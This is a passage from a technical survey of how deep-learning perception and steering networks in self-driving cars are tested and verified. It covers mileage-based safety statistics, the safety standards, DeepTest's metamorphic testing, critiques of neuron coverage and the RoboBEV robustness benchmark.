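# Testing and verifying deep learning in self-driving cars: methods, trials on real systems and open problems

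## How neural networks drive a car, and why driving more miles does not settle their safety

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver. The software has to work out from cameras and other sensors what surrounds the car, and engineers now build that part mostly from neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from examples. People mark the cyclists in a large collection of pictures, rather than writing rules for recognising them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's output agrees with the marks. The results are good enough that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. But engineers cannot predict a neural network's failures by reading it, so researchers have looked for other ways of deciding whether the car is safe.

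SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels of automation based on how much of the driving the car does itself. Up to Level 2, the car may steer and brake, but the driver remains responsible. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions and needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, also handles its own failures, but only within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developers designed it for. A Level 5 car would have no such limits.

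### One camera frame, from pixels to brakes

The driving stack is all the software that turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual stack as a chain of separate modules for sensing, perception, planning and control. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour, about 13 metres a second, when a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead.

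The camera produces a frame of perhaps two million pixels, each with three colour values. Radar and lidar (a laser scanner that returns a cloud of points in three dimensions) provide their own readings. Perception, the part of the stack that finds and locates road users, lanes and signs, passes the frame through a detection network. The network's early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later layers respond to combinations of these, and the last layer outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, such as "pedestrian, 0.91". The software discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold. It then matches the remaining boxes with the lidar points, which place the pedestrian at 30 metres, and locates the car by comparing the lidar points with a detailed stored map. The extra sensors matter because glare and shadow degrade a camera image far more than a lidar scan. *10 AI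 Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, calls multiple kinds of sensor indispensable.

Planning, the part of the stack that chooses the car's path and speed, begins with a forecast. A second network uses the woman's positions over the last few frames to estimate where she will be in the next few seconds. If her likely path crosses the lane, the behaviour planner chooses to yield, and the motion planner computes a speed profile that stops the car before it reaches her. The control module turns that profile into brake commands and keeps correcting for the difference between planned and actual speed. With firm braking, at 6 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 15 metres.

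Half of the distance remains, but a small error early in the chain quickly uses it up. Suppose the woman wears a dark coat and her score stays under the threshold for half a second. The planner receives only a list of objects, not the picture, and nothing on the list requires braking. The car travels almost seven more metres before it begins to slow, even though planning and control both work as intended.

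An end-to-end model replaces the chain of modules with one network, or several trained jointly, that turns sensor data into a path or a driving command. It learns from sensor recordings paired with the right commands, so nobody has to decide in advance which intermediate facts matter. The model can in principle use details that a box labelled "pedestrian" leaves out, such as whether the person is looking at the car or at a phone. However, its failures are harder to diagnose. When a modular car brakes late, an engineer can check the list of objects to see whether perception missed a pedestrian or planning misjudged the pedestrian's path. A pure end-to-end model has no such list, although some jointly trained designs keep intermediate outputs. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, which began at Nagoya University, are modular stacks that recur in the research because their code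 is open.

### Why ordinary software testing fits badly

The specification for a program that fires an airbag states how hard and for how long the car must decelerate before the bag inflates. A tester can therefore calculate the right answer for any input. Engineers can also read the code line by line and measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run.

A detection network has no specification of the same kind, because nobody can define "pedestrian" by pixel values. The labelled pictures serve as a substitute for a definition, but nobody can list everything they leave out. Pedestrians may use wheelchairs, carry ladders or push prams, and Waymo's engineers have simulated rare events such as a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus.

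Reading the code does not help much either, because the code only multiplies and adds, and what the network has learned is in the weights. Test coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, also gives almost no information, because a single picture runs practically every line. For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature and held a series of workshops with automotive experts in Sweden. They concluded that code review and exhaustive coverage testing, which the main automotive safety standard then prescribed, do not apply to networks with hundreds of millions of weights.

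Retraining a neural network may alter every weight in it, so engineers cannot just rerun the tests that cover the changed parts, as a programmer can after repairing the code of an airbag controller. If engineers add a thousand pictures of people in dark coats and retrain the network, it will probably detect such people better. Its detection of children on scooters may improve or get worse, and engineers can find out only by measuring it again.

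### Testing, falsification and proof

A test runs the system on a chosen input and checks the result against a requirement, for example that the car never comes within a metre of a pedestrian. Passing shows only that the system met the requirement on that input, so much of the work is choosing inputs. For a whole car, the input is a scenario, which describes how a traffic situation unfolds and has parameters the tester can vary, such as speeds and delays.

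Falsification automates the choice by searching for a test case in which the system breaks a stated requirement. The engineer first turns the requirement into a number. If the car must stay at least one metre from the pedestrian, the number can be the smallest gap between them during the run, minus one metre. A search algorithm then varies the woman's walking speed and the moment she steps out, keeps the combinations that make the number smaller, and stops when it turns negative. A negative number means the car broke the requirement, and engineers can replay that run. If the search ends without one, the system may be safe, or the algorithm may have missed the cases in which it fails.

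Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. For a steering network, the proof often gives a bound, which is an interval guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for that set. For example, a bound might be that if each pixel of a frame becomes up to 5% brighter or darker, the steering angle stays between -1 and +2 degrees. This guarantee is much stronger than any number of passed tests, but it does not cover inputs outside the set.

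Tests also differ in whether the system's output changes the input it receives next. It does in a closed-loop test, which runs in simulation or on a road, but not in an open-loop test, which runs on recorded data. If a model holds a heading that is one degree off, an open-loop test records a one-degree error on every frame, which looks harmless, because the recording continues from where the human driver went. In a closed-loop test at 30 miles an hour, the same error moves the car nearly half a metre sideways in two seconds, and the next frame shows the road from a position that may be rare in the training data. Errors can compound in this way, and an open-loop score does not measure that effect.

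### Five places to test

Researchers test driving systems in five settings, which differ in what reacts to the car and whether the test includes the perception network.

| Setting | What reacts to the car | Perception network | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Nothing (open loop) | Runs on real sensor data | Error rates over very many real frames | What follows from a wrong output |
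| Simulation | Simulated traffic | Runs only if the simulator produces sensor data | Crashes and near misses in thousands of variants, at no risk | Whether the real car would do the same |
| Mixed reality | Simulated traffic around a real car on a real track | Usually plays no part in finding the simulated road users | Real braking, steering and delays in dangerous traffic | Whether the cameras would have picked out those road users |
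| Test track | Dummies and staged vehicles | Runs on real sensor data | The whole car, from lens to tyres, in a repeatable situation | More than a small selection of situations |
| Public road | Real traffic | Runs on real sensor data | Performance in conditions that nobody designed | Rare dangers on demand, or the same event twice |

The third column matters because many simulated tests give the planner a perfect list of objects, with every pedestrian in the right place. A driving system can pass thousands of these tests even if its detection network would have missed half the pedestrians. Even when a simulator produces camera images, a simulation gap remains, which is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the same situation on a real road. The images may lack the grain and glare of a real camera, and the simulated brakes may engage too early.

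### What miles can prove

Testing on public roads avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but deaths are so rare per mile that a developer would have to drive a very long way to show that its cars are safe. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Google's test fleet, from which Waymo grew, had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time of the report.

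Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the probability of a mile without one. If every mile carries the same risk, the probability of n miles without a death is Rⁿ. A fleet that completes n such miles supports the claim "our rate is below F" with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, and solving for the distance gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3. When F is tiny, the denominator is about −F. The distance is therefore about 3/F, or 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), which is about 275 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

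To measure a death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists. Injuries and crashes happen far more often than deaths, so measuring their rates takes fewer miles.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
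|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety*, an SAE paper of 2020, objects that RAND, the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye and Volvo all arrived at billions of miles by using the Gaussian distribution, which it calls inaccurate for low crash numbers. The objection is sound, but it matters mainly for cars that are much safer than people. For a 20% improvement, Kalra and Paddock's formula assumes about a hundred deaths, enough for the Gaussian approximation to hold. For an 80% improvement, the formula gives 177 million miles, which must be wrong because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. The 275 million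 figure does not use the approximation, so the objection does not affect it.

The human death rate has hardly changed since. The US road safety agency's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (NHTSA, 2026) puts it at 1.10 per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. At the 2025 rate, the required distance without a death is 272 million miles. The fleets, however, have grown. Waymo reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles in February 2026, and the total had passed 300 million by late October, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). Tesla is far behind, with its robotaxis reaching 10 million miles in December. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that the company did not make clear whether this count includes supervised driving.

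So one company has driven the distance that looked out of reach in 2016, and those miles are useful evidence about common events. Waymo claims that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). The company puts the reduction at 82%, which implies roughly 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 predicted by its human benchmark. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, but a badly chosen benchmark could, and Loupia cautions that the result depends on the method. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over some 50 million miles.

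The evidence on deaths is weaker. Human drivers would average only 3.3 deaths in 300 million miles, so the comparison depends on a few events. The 272 million figure also requires a record with no deaths, regardless of fault, because the human rate counts every death too. With one death the required distance rises to about 430 million miles, and with two to about 570 million. The national rate also averages over rural highways, motorcycles and every kind of weather, while a robotaxi keeps to its ODD. If human drivers on the same streets cause half as many deaths per mile, the required distance doubles.

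The formula also assumes the same risk in every mile, and therefore the same car. Waymo's total grew by about 12 million miles a month between February and October. If a company driving at that pace released a retrained network every month, each version would drive only 12 million miles. A month without a death would show, at 95% confidence, only that the version causes fewer than 25 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than twenty times the human rate. Earlier miles are still some evidence of safety if the new version resembles the old one in every respect that matters, but the mileage cannot establish that resemblance, and retraining puts it in doubt. Moving into snow or onto motorways raises the same problem even if the software stays the same.

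A more basic objection is that the miles come too late. Kalra and Paddock asked how a developer could demonstrate safety before releasing the cars, whereas Waymo gathered most of its miles while carrying passengers. That record helps in deciding whether to continue a service, but it was not available when someone had to decide whether to start it.

### What the standards require

Four standards describe what a developer should do before that decision. Under ISO 26262, as Borg and colleagues summarise it, a manufacturer lists the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rates each by exposure, severity and the driver's ability to control it. The ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and checking practices. A network that overlooks a woman in a dark coat is behaving as its training made it behave, which is not a malfunction. ISO 21448, on the "safety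 of the intended functionality", covers such shortcomings. It requires developers to search for the conditions that trigger them, consider foreseeable misuse, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both standards' ideas to machine learning and calls for safety requirements on the trained component, control over the quality and coverage of its data, and monitoring after release. UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use (Waymo's recall over school buses raised doubts about one). It leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. None of the four standards sets a number of miles, and when Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) examined American law, the federal vehicle safety standards did not address automated driving systems.

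### Three directions of research

The standards thus call for evidence and leave open where it should come from. Researchers have pursued three sources.

Some researchers try to train networks for robustness, which is how well a network keeps its performance when fog, a dirty lens or a deliberate attack degrades or alters its input. They study how bad the input can get before detection fails, and whether different training can change that limit. Their results describe the network, and further work is needed to learn how a given loss of detection affects a moving car.

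Others generate scenarios to find which situations within the ODD make a particular system fail. Most of this work runs in simulation, where a crash harms no one, and some of it estimates how often failures would occur from far fewer tests than ordinary driving would take. Practitioners also see the most left to do in this area. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people who work on testing, more than half of them at research institutes, and found demand for more varied rare cases, a smaller gap between simulation and road, and better criteria for judging a test. Respondents volunteered, so the survey is better evidence of what specialists complain about than of how common each complaint is.

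The remaining approach is to prove formally that no input in a stated set will make the system break a requirement. This is difficult partly because the computation grows quickly with the size of the network, and partly because the set itself can be hard to specify. A mathematician can write down "every version of this frame up to 5% brighter", but nobody has yet done the same for "every frame with a pedestrian in it".

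## DeepTest: altered road images as tests for steering networks

Nobody can list every possible frame with a pedestrian in it, but a tester can use software to alter a real frame in a way that should not matter to a driver, such as by adding light rain. If a network steers right on the dry frame and left on the rainy one, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) used this idea to build what they described as the first systematic, automated tool for testing cars driven by neural networks. They applied it to three end-to-end models that turn the view from a front camera into a steering angle. The tests ran in open loop on recorded data. They exercised perception because each model processed the altered pixels itself.

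### Testing without a correct answer

Each original frame is recorded with the human driver's steering angle, but an altered frame has no recorded angle, and paying people to label thousands of altered frames would remove most of the benefit of generating them automatically. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing the outputs for two related inputs. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 40 degrees can still check that a program gives the same value for 140 degrees. Similarly, a tester can check that adding rain, fog or slight blur to a frame leaves the network's steering angle nearly unchanged.

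"Nearly" needs a number, because several angles are safe on the same piece of road and a demand for identical angles would produce many false alarms. Tian and colleagues based the tolerance on the errors that the network already makes on unaltered frames. An altered frame passes if

(h − a)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where h is the human driver's angle on the original frame, a is the network's angle on the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original frames. The tester chooses λ, and a larger value gives fewer alarms. The main results use λ = 5.

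The networks express angles as fractions of 25 degrees, the largest angle in the data. *DeepTest* lists an MSE of 0.06 for a network called Chauffeur. Suppose the human driver steered 4 degrees to the right, and Chauffeur steers 3 degrees to the left after the tool adds rain to the frame. The difference is 7 degrees, or 0.28 on the network's scale, and its square is about 0.08. The limit is 5 × 0.06 = 0.30, so the frame passes. Any error up to 13.7 degrees would pass, which seems far too lenient.

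The listed value is probably a root mean squared error that was mislabelled. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) lists 0.058 as Chauffeur's published root mean squared error. Squaring 0.06 gives an MSE of 0.0036 and a limit of 0.018, which corresponds to 3.4 degrees. With that limit, the same rainy frame fails. The published tables do not show which value the tool used, so readers cannot work out from them how many degrees of error a reported failure involved.

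Some alterations, such as rotating a picture by 30 degrees, can change the correct steering, so Tian and colleagues filtered the simple alterations. They counted failures only for types and strengths of alteration that kept the network's average error within 0.03 of its original value. They did not apply this filter to rain, fog or combinations of alterations. The filter removes many unfair tests, but it can also remove good ones. If brighter pictures made the network fail on most frames, the average error would rise and the filter would discard the alteration that engineers most need to know about.

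### Choosing alterations by neuron coverage

DeepTest could change an image's brightness or contrast, blur it, add fog or rain, and shift, scale, shear or rotate it. These alterations can vary in strength and be combined, so there are too many possibilities to try them all. Tian and colleagues used neuron coverage to choose among them, a measure that Pei and colleagues had proposed in *DeepXplore* (2017) as a replacement for code coverage.

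A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network's layers. It outputs a number, which is large when the input contains whatever pattern the neuron responds to. The measure is

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test image activates / all neurons in the network.

In *DeepTest*, a neuron counts as active when its output, rescaled against the rest of its layer, exceeds 0.2. Here is an invented network with five neurons and three test images:

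| Neuron | Original frame | With rain | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Coverage so far | 2/5 = 40% | 3/5 = 60% | 3/5 = 60% |

DeepTest's search applies two randomly chosen alterations to a frame and measures neuron coverage. If coverage rises, the search saves the new image, gives priority to the alterations that produced it, and alters the image further. For example, it would keep a rainy version of a frame that activates a neuron for the first time, but discard a blurred version that activates no new neurons. After a set number of failed attempts, it moves on to another frame.

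The guided search raised coverage efficiently. The 100 recorded frames activated 46% of the neurons in the part of Chauffeur that processes images. Adding 7,000 altered versions without guidance raised this to 75%, while the guided search reached 88% with only 254 images.

*DeepTest* offered little evidence that raising coverage is worthwhile. Tian and colleagues showed that coverage varied with the steering angle, and argued that high coverage therefore means varied behaviour. The correlation was strong in one network (0.78) but very weak in the other two (−0.10 and −0.11), and these figures do not show whether higher coverage reveals more failures.

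### What the tool found

The three networks were entries in a public competition run by Udacity, an online education company. Rambo, which placed second, itself combines three networks and takes the differences between successive frames as input. Chauffeur, which placed third, uses the previous 100 frames as well as the current one. Epoch, which placed sixth, is a single network. Tian and colleagues trained it themselves because its trained weights were not public.

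With λ = 5, the tool reported 6,339 failures:

| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combinations from the guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 |
| Seven simple alterations | 152 | 129 | 49 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 |

Rambo's failures in fog make up almost two-thirds of the total. These 4,112 failures may well have a single cause, so the total is a poor measure of how many different faults the networks had. The total also depends heavily on the tolerance. Raising λ from 5 to 10 cuts the rain failures from 741 to 63 but leaves 2,801 of the 4,448 fog failures. The differences between networks are more informative. Chauffeur had the most trouble with rain and Rambo with fog, which an engineer could not have learned from their similar scores in the competition.

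Tian and colleagues inspected the reported failures and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms in which the steering was safe. They acknowledged that this judgement was subjective.

They then retrained Epoch on its original data plus two-thirds of the foggy and rainy images, and tested it on the remaining third. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and from 0.10 to 0.09 on unaltered frames. So the network learned to cope with artificial fog without getting worse on clear roads. However, the random split of a video puts nearly identical neighbouring frames into both the training and test sets, and Photoshop filters had produced the fog in both. The result does not show that Epoch would steer better in real fog. (Later work on degraded images, such as the RoboBEV benchmark, tests robustness more broadly.)

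### Does higher coverage make a better test?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They created test sets with different levels of coverage using adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that search for small pixel changes that make a network err. They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly over the neurons, and varied its weight to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. Six of their eight networks classified handwritten digits or small photographs, and the other two were steering networks that used an NVIDIA design and Udacity's frames.

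They then calculated how coverage correlated with the share of images that made the network fail, for each network, attack and activation threshold. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time without the extra term and 35% at its highest weight. For the steering networks, the correlations lay between −0.45 and 0.30.

Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. In one set of results for a steering network, coverage had a correlation of 0.97 with a standard measure of how much the images differed from the originals. Higher coverage could also make the test sets unbalanced. When the researchers raised coverage on a balanced set of digits by about 40%, the network classified 45% of the images as eights, apparently because eights activate more neurons than other digits.

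Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran the public code of DeepTest and DeepXplore, because results for adversarial pixel changes may not carry over to alterations such as rain. They found no strong link between coverage and failures there either. Many of the generated driving scenes had turned completely white while keeping their original steering angles, so wrong steering on them did not show a fault in the network. DeepTest's search could produce such images by stacking alterations. One brightness step adds up to 100 to each pixel value, and the usual maximum is 255, so three steps of 100 turn even a black pixel white.

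Neuron coverage can also be complete when important situations are untested. Suppose one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A single picture containing both activates both neurons and gives full coverage, although nobody has tested a stop sign on an empty road. The measure also saturates easily. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and one of Rambo's three networks already had 97% coverage from the 100 unaltered frames.

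Retraining is another way to judge coverage, since a good test set should help engineers improve the network. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained networks on images generated with guidance from various coverage measures. The networks got better at handling the kinds of alteration in those images but not at withstanding standard adversarial attacks, and their quality did not rise steadily with coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) extended the comparison to more networks and datasets, and again higher coverage brought no improvement.

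Yuan and colleagues accepted that the original measure was crude, and in 2023 they replaced its on-or-off count with the variance of each neuron's output and the correlations between neurons. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showed that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the first two images. Yuan and colleagues had proposed counting only images that raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the images. The same four images score 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. In experiments, order changed the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when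 to stop. Two of the critics had earlier devised a rival measure, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and called the evidence linking coverage to a network's quality "generally discouraging". They consider it an open question whether quality assurance can be based on coverage. One 2025 study in their review used metamorphic testing to measure failures, as DeepTest does. In that study, some coverage measures correlated with failures, but the correlation varied with the size of the test set, the alteration and the dataset.

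These results weaken the case for DeepTest's coverage-guided search much more than the case for metamorphic testing. The guided search produced only 820 of the 6,339 failures. The other 5,519 came from applying rain, fog and simple alterations and checking the steering angle, which doesn't require measuring neuron coverage.

### When the network has to steer

DeepTest judges each frame separately, which is a more serious limitation for a car. Ul Haq and colleagues measured what such tests miss, using Chauffeur and two other networks from the Udacity competition, Autumn and Komanda. They set up 90 scenarios with varied roads, weather and traffic in PreScan, a commercial simulator. In the open-loop version, the simulator drove the car correctly and the network only predicted a steering angle for each image. In the closed-loop version, the network's predicted angle steered the simulated car.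 Both versions used simulated images.

A network failed the open-loop test if its average error reached 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car strayed about a metre from the centre of its lane. The researchers chose 2.5 degrees to match the one-metre limit, because a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour and pointing 2.5 degrees off course drifts about that far in 2.7 seconds.

| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Failed only in closed loop | Failed only in open loop |
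|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

The closed-loop tests revealed 224 failures, and the open-loop tests caught only 74 of them. Both exceptions in the last column were borderline cases in which the road ended before the car had drifted far enough.

Most of the missed failures came from small errors that added up. In one scenario the network's steering error stayed below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. The average error does not reveal this, because it is the same whether the errors cancel out or all push the car to one side.

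Closed-loop simulation is slow, with some scenarios taking 20 to 30 minutes, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which the faster test would be enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios, but no rule predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy. The clearest pattern was that the tests disagreed about 95% of the time for Autumn on curved roads.

The exact proportions probably do not carry over to current driving systems. These networks failed at least 80% of the closed-loop scenarios, whereas a robotaxi rarely leaves its lane. The simulated images also put Chauffeur at a disadvantage. When the researchers matched simulated sequences with similar real ones, Chauffeur's average error differed between the two by more than 2.5 degrees in about a third of the pairs, compared with fewer than one in twenty for the other two networks. But small errors accumulate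 in any network that steers by its own output, even one without these weaknesses.

DeepTest's count can therefore mislead, because it leaves out small, persistent errors that would take the car off the road and includes large errors that might last for only one frame. At 20 frames a second and 30 kilometres an hour, a car that points 10 degrees off course for one frame moves only about 7 centimetres sideways. A tester also needs to know whether the error persists in the next frames and whether the network recovers once the car has moved.

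### Choosing which frames to label

Recorded frames remain useful because they are real and plentiful. One camera running at 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour. The recording includes steering angles, but people have to draw the boxes around pedestrians that a detection network needs, so a developer has to decide which frames they should label first.

Researchers usually score an ordering by how early the failures appear in it. If the network fails on 2 of 10 frames, the standard measure, called APFD, is 0.90 when those two come first and 0.10 when they come last. One way to order the frames is to start with those on which the network is least certain. DeepGini, a widely used method, squares the probabilities a classifier gives to the possible labels, adds the squares and subtracts the sum from 1. A frame with probabilities of 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "signpost" scores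 0.5, while one with 0.98 and 0.02 scores about 0.04, so the first goes to a human labeller sooner. The method will miss a pedestrian whom the network confidently takes for a signpost. It also does not apply directly to a steering network that outputs a single angle, because such a network produces no label probabilities.

Another approach measures surprise, which is how far the network's pattern of internal activity differs from the patterns produced by the training images. Guo and colleagues describe two studies from 2024 in which coverage based on surprise indicated errors better than measures that count active neurons.

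It is uncertain how well either approach would work on a car maker's recordings. The research that Guo and colleagues reviewed mostly used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which contain handwritten digits and general photographs rather than industrial driving data. Video adds a difficulty that these datasets mostly lack. The hundred most uncertain frames may all come from the same five seconds at one junction, so a useful selection has to be varied as well as difficult. Guo and colleagues also found that studies rely on a narrow set of measures, mainly accuracy, and called for more attention to the cost of labelling. Even a perfect ordering would find only errors that are visible in a single frame. It would miss the scenario in which Ul Haq and colleagues' car left its lane with less than 1 degree of error on every image.

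## RoboBEV and adversarial training: making networks withstand bad weather and hostile inputs

Tian and colleagues showed that a steering network could learn to cope with artificial fog. Researchers have since tried to measure and improve the robustness of many more networks. Some study how much of its performance a network keeps in snow, in darkness or with broken cameras. Others study attackers, who can compute the most damaging change to an input, and train networks to withstand it.

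RoboBEV is a benchmark that tests how well multi-camera detectors handle ordinary problems such as bad weather. Xie, Kong and colleagues introduced it in *RoboBEV* (2023) and extended it to 33 perception models in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024). A journal version followed in 2025. The tests run in open loop on recorded data and include the perception network but no planner, so they count missed and misplaced road users rather than crashes.

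### A map from six cameras

The recordings come from nuScenes, a public dataset whose cars carry six cameras facing in different directions. A bird's-eye-view detector turns the six pictures into one map of the surroundings seen from above. On the map, each road user has a box giving its position in metres, size, heading and speed, which is the information a planner needs. Estimating distance is the hard part, because a picture shows an object's direction but not how far away it is.

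Some detectors, such as BEVDet, estimate a distance for every pixel and use it to place what the picture shows on the map. Others, such as DETR3D, skip this step. They start from candidate positions around the car, calculate where each would appear in the pictures, and examine the pictures there. The difference matters in bad weather. If snow makes BEVDet place a van 10 metres too far away, the later layers process a map with the van in the wrong place.

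### Eight corruptions and two scores

Xie and colleagues applied eight corruptions, at three strengths each, to the 36,114 images in the nuScenes validation set, which gave 866,736 test images. Brightness, darkness, fog and snow imitate light and weather. Motion blur and fewer colours imitate the limits of the camera. The last two corruptions imitate broken equipment. One removes two, four or five of the six cameras, and the other drops frames at random.

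The nuScenes detection score runs from 0 to 1. Half of it depends on finding the road users, and the other half on getting their position, size, heading, speed and other attributes right. RoboBEV derives two measures from this score. One of them, retained performance, is the average score under a corruption divided by the score on clean images. A detector that scores 0.50 on clean images and averages 0.30 over the three strengths of snow retains 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%.

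Corruption error compares a detector with a reference, for which the researchers chose DETR3D:

corruption error = (1 − detector's average score) / (1 − DETR3D's average score).

If DETR3D averages 0.28 in the same snow, the detector's corruption error is 0.70 / 0.72, or 97%. An error below 100% means the detector performs better than DETR3D.

A detector can score well on clean images but lose much of that score when the images are corrupted. Sparse4D scores 0.54 on clean images and DETR3D only 0.42, but Sparse4D retains 55% of its score on corrupted images and DETR3D retains 71%. Both therefore score about 0.30 on corrupted images, and Sparse4D's corruption error is almost exactly 100%.

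Both measures also average over the three strengths, which can hide a sudden failure. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tested a driving model built on a network that processes language and images. The model's planned path was off by 0.39 metres on clean images and 0.40 metres in moderate darkness, but by 0.91 metres in severe darkness. An engineer setting the limits of an ODD needs to know where that jump occurs.

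### Which designs held up

The camera-only detectors retained between 28% and 77% of their original performance. The table gives the percentage for four of them. The second BEVDet differs from the first only in its pre-training, and SOLOFusion combines current images with earlier ones.

| Corruption | DETR3D | BEVDet | BEVDet, pre-trained | SOLOFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 95 | 66 | 69 | 80 |
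| Fog | 93 | 64 | 55 | 83 |
| Fewer colours | 75 | 66 | 80 | 75 |
| Missing cameras | 68 | 68 | 65 | 71 |
| Darkness | 66 | 29 | 37 | 49 |
| Motion blur | 63 | 58 | 69 | 68 |
| Missing frames | 62 | 53 | 52 | 64 |
| Snow | 45 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| Average | 71 | 53 | 56 | 65 |

Detectors that estimate depth retained between 28% and 65% of their performance, compared with 55% to 77% for those that do not. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the depth estimates, which were largest in snow and darkness, where performance also fell most. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth estimation, because most of the depth-based detectors also used much smaller images than the others (704 by 256 pixels) and fewer of them were pre-trained.

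The two BEVDet columns make a fairer comparison. For the pre-trained version, the researchers started from the weights of FCOS3D, a detector already trained to locate objects in 3D from a single image. This raised the retained share by 15 percentage points with fewer colours, 10 with motion blur and 8 in darkness. It lowered the share in fog by about 10 points and did not help with missing cameras or frames. The clean score fell slightly, from 0.388 to 0.378.

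Earlier frames helped when cameras failed, since a pedestrian recorded before the failure can stay on the map for a while. With two, four or five cameras missing, SOLOFusion retained 71% of its normal score when it used both a short and a long history, and 65% with either alone. The version with both histories also had the lowest corruption error of all the detectors, 93%. However, some other detectors that use past frames did no better than those without them.

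Lidar also helped, within limits. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, scored 0.71 on clean data and 0.68 when the researchers darkened the pictures. A version with lidar alone scored 0.69, so using the dark pictures was slightly worse than using none. When the researchers kept the cameras but removed all lidar points outside a 90-degree sector ahead of the car, the score fell to 0.33, below the 0.41 of a version trained on cameras alone. Training on both sensors had made the network depend on the lidar, which is a weakness if rain or snow degrades it.

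### Training on degraded images

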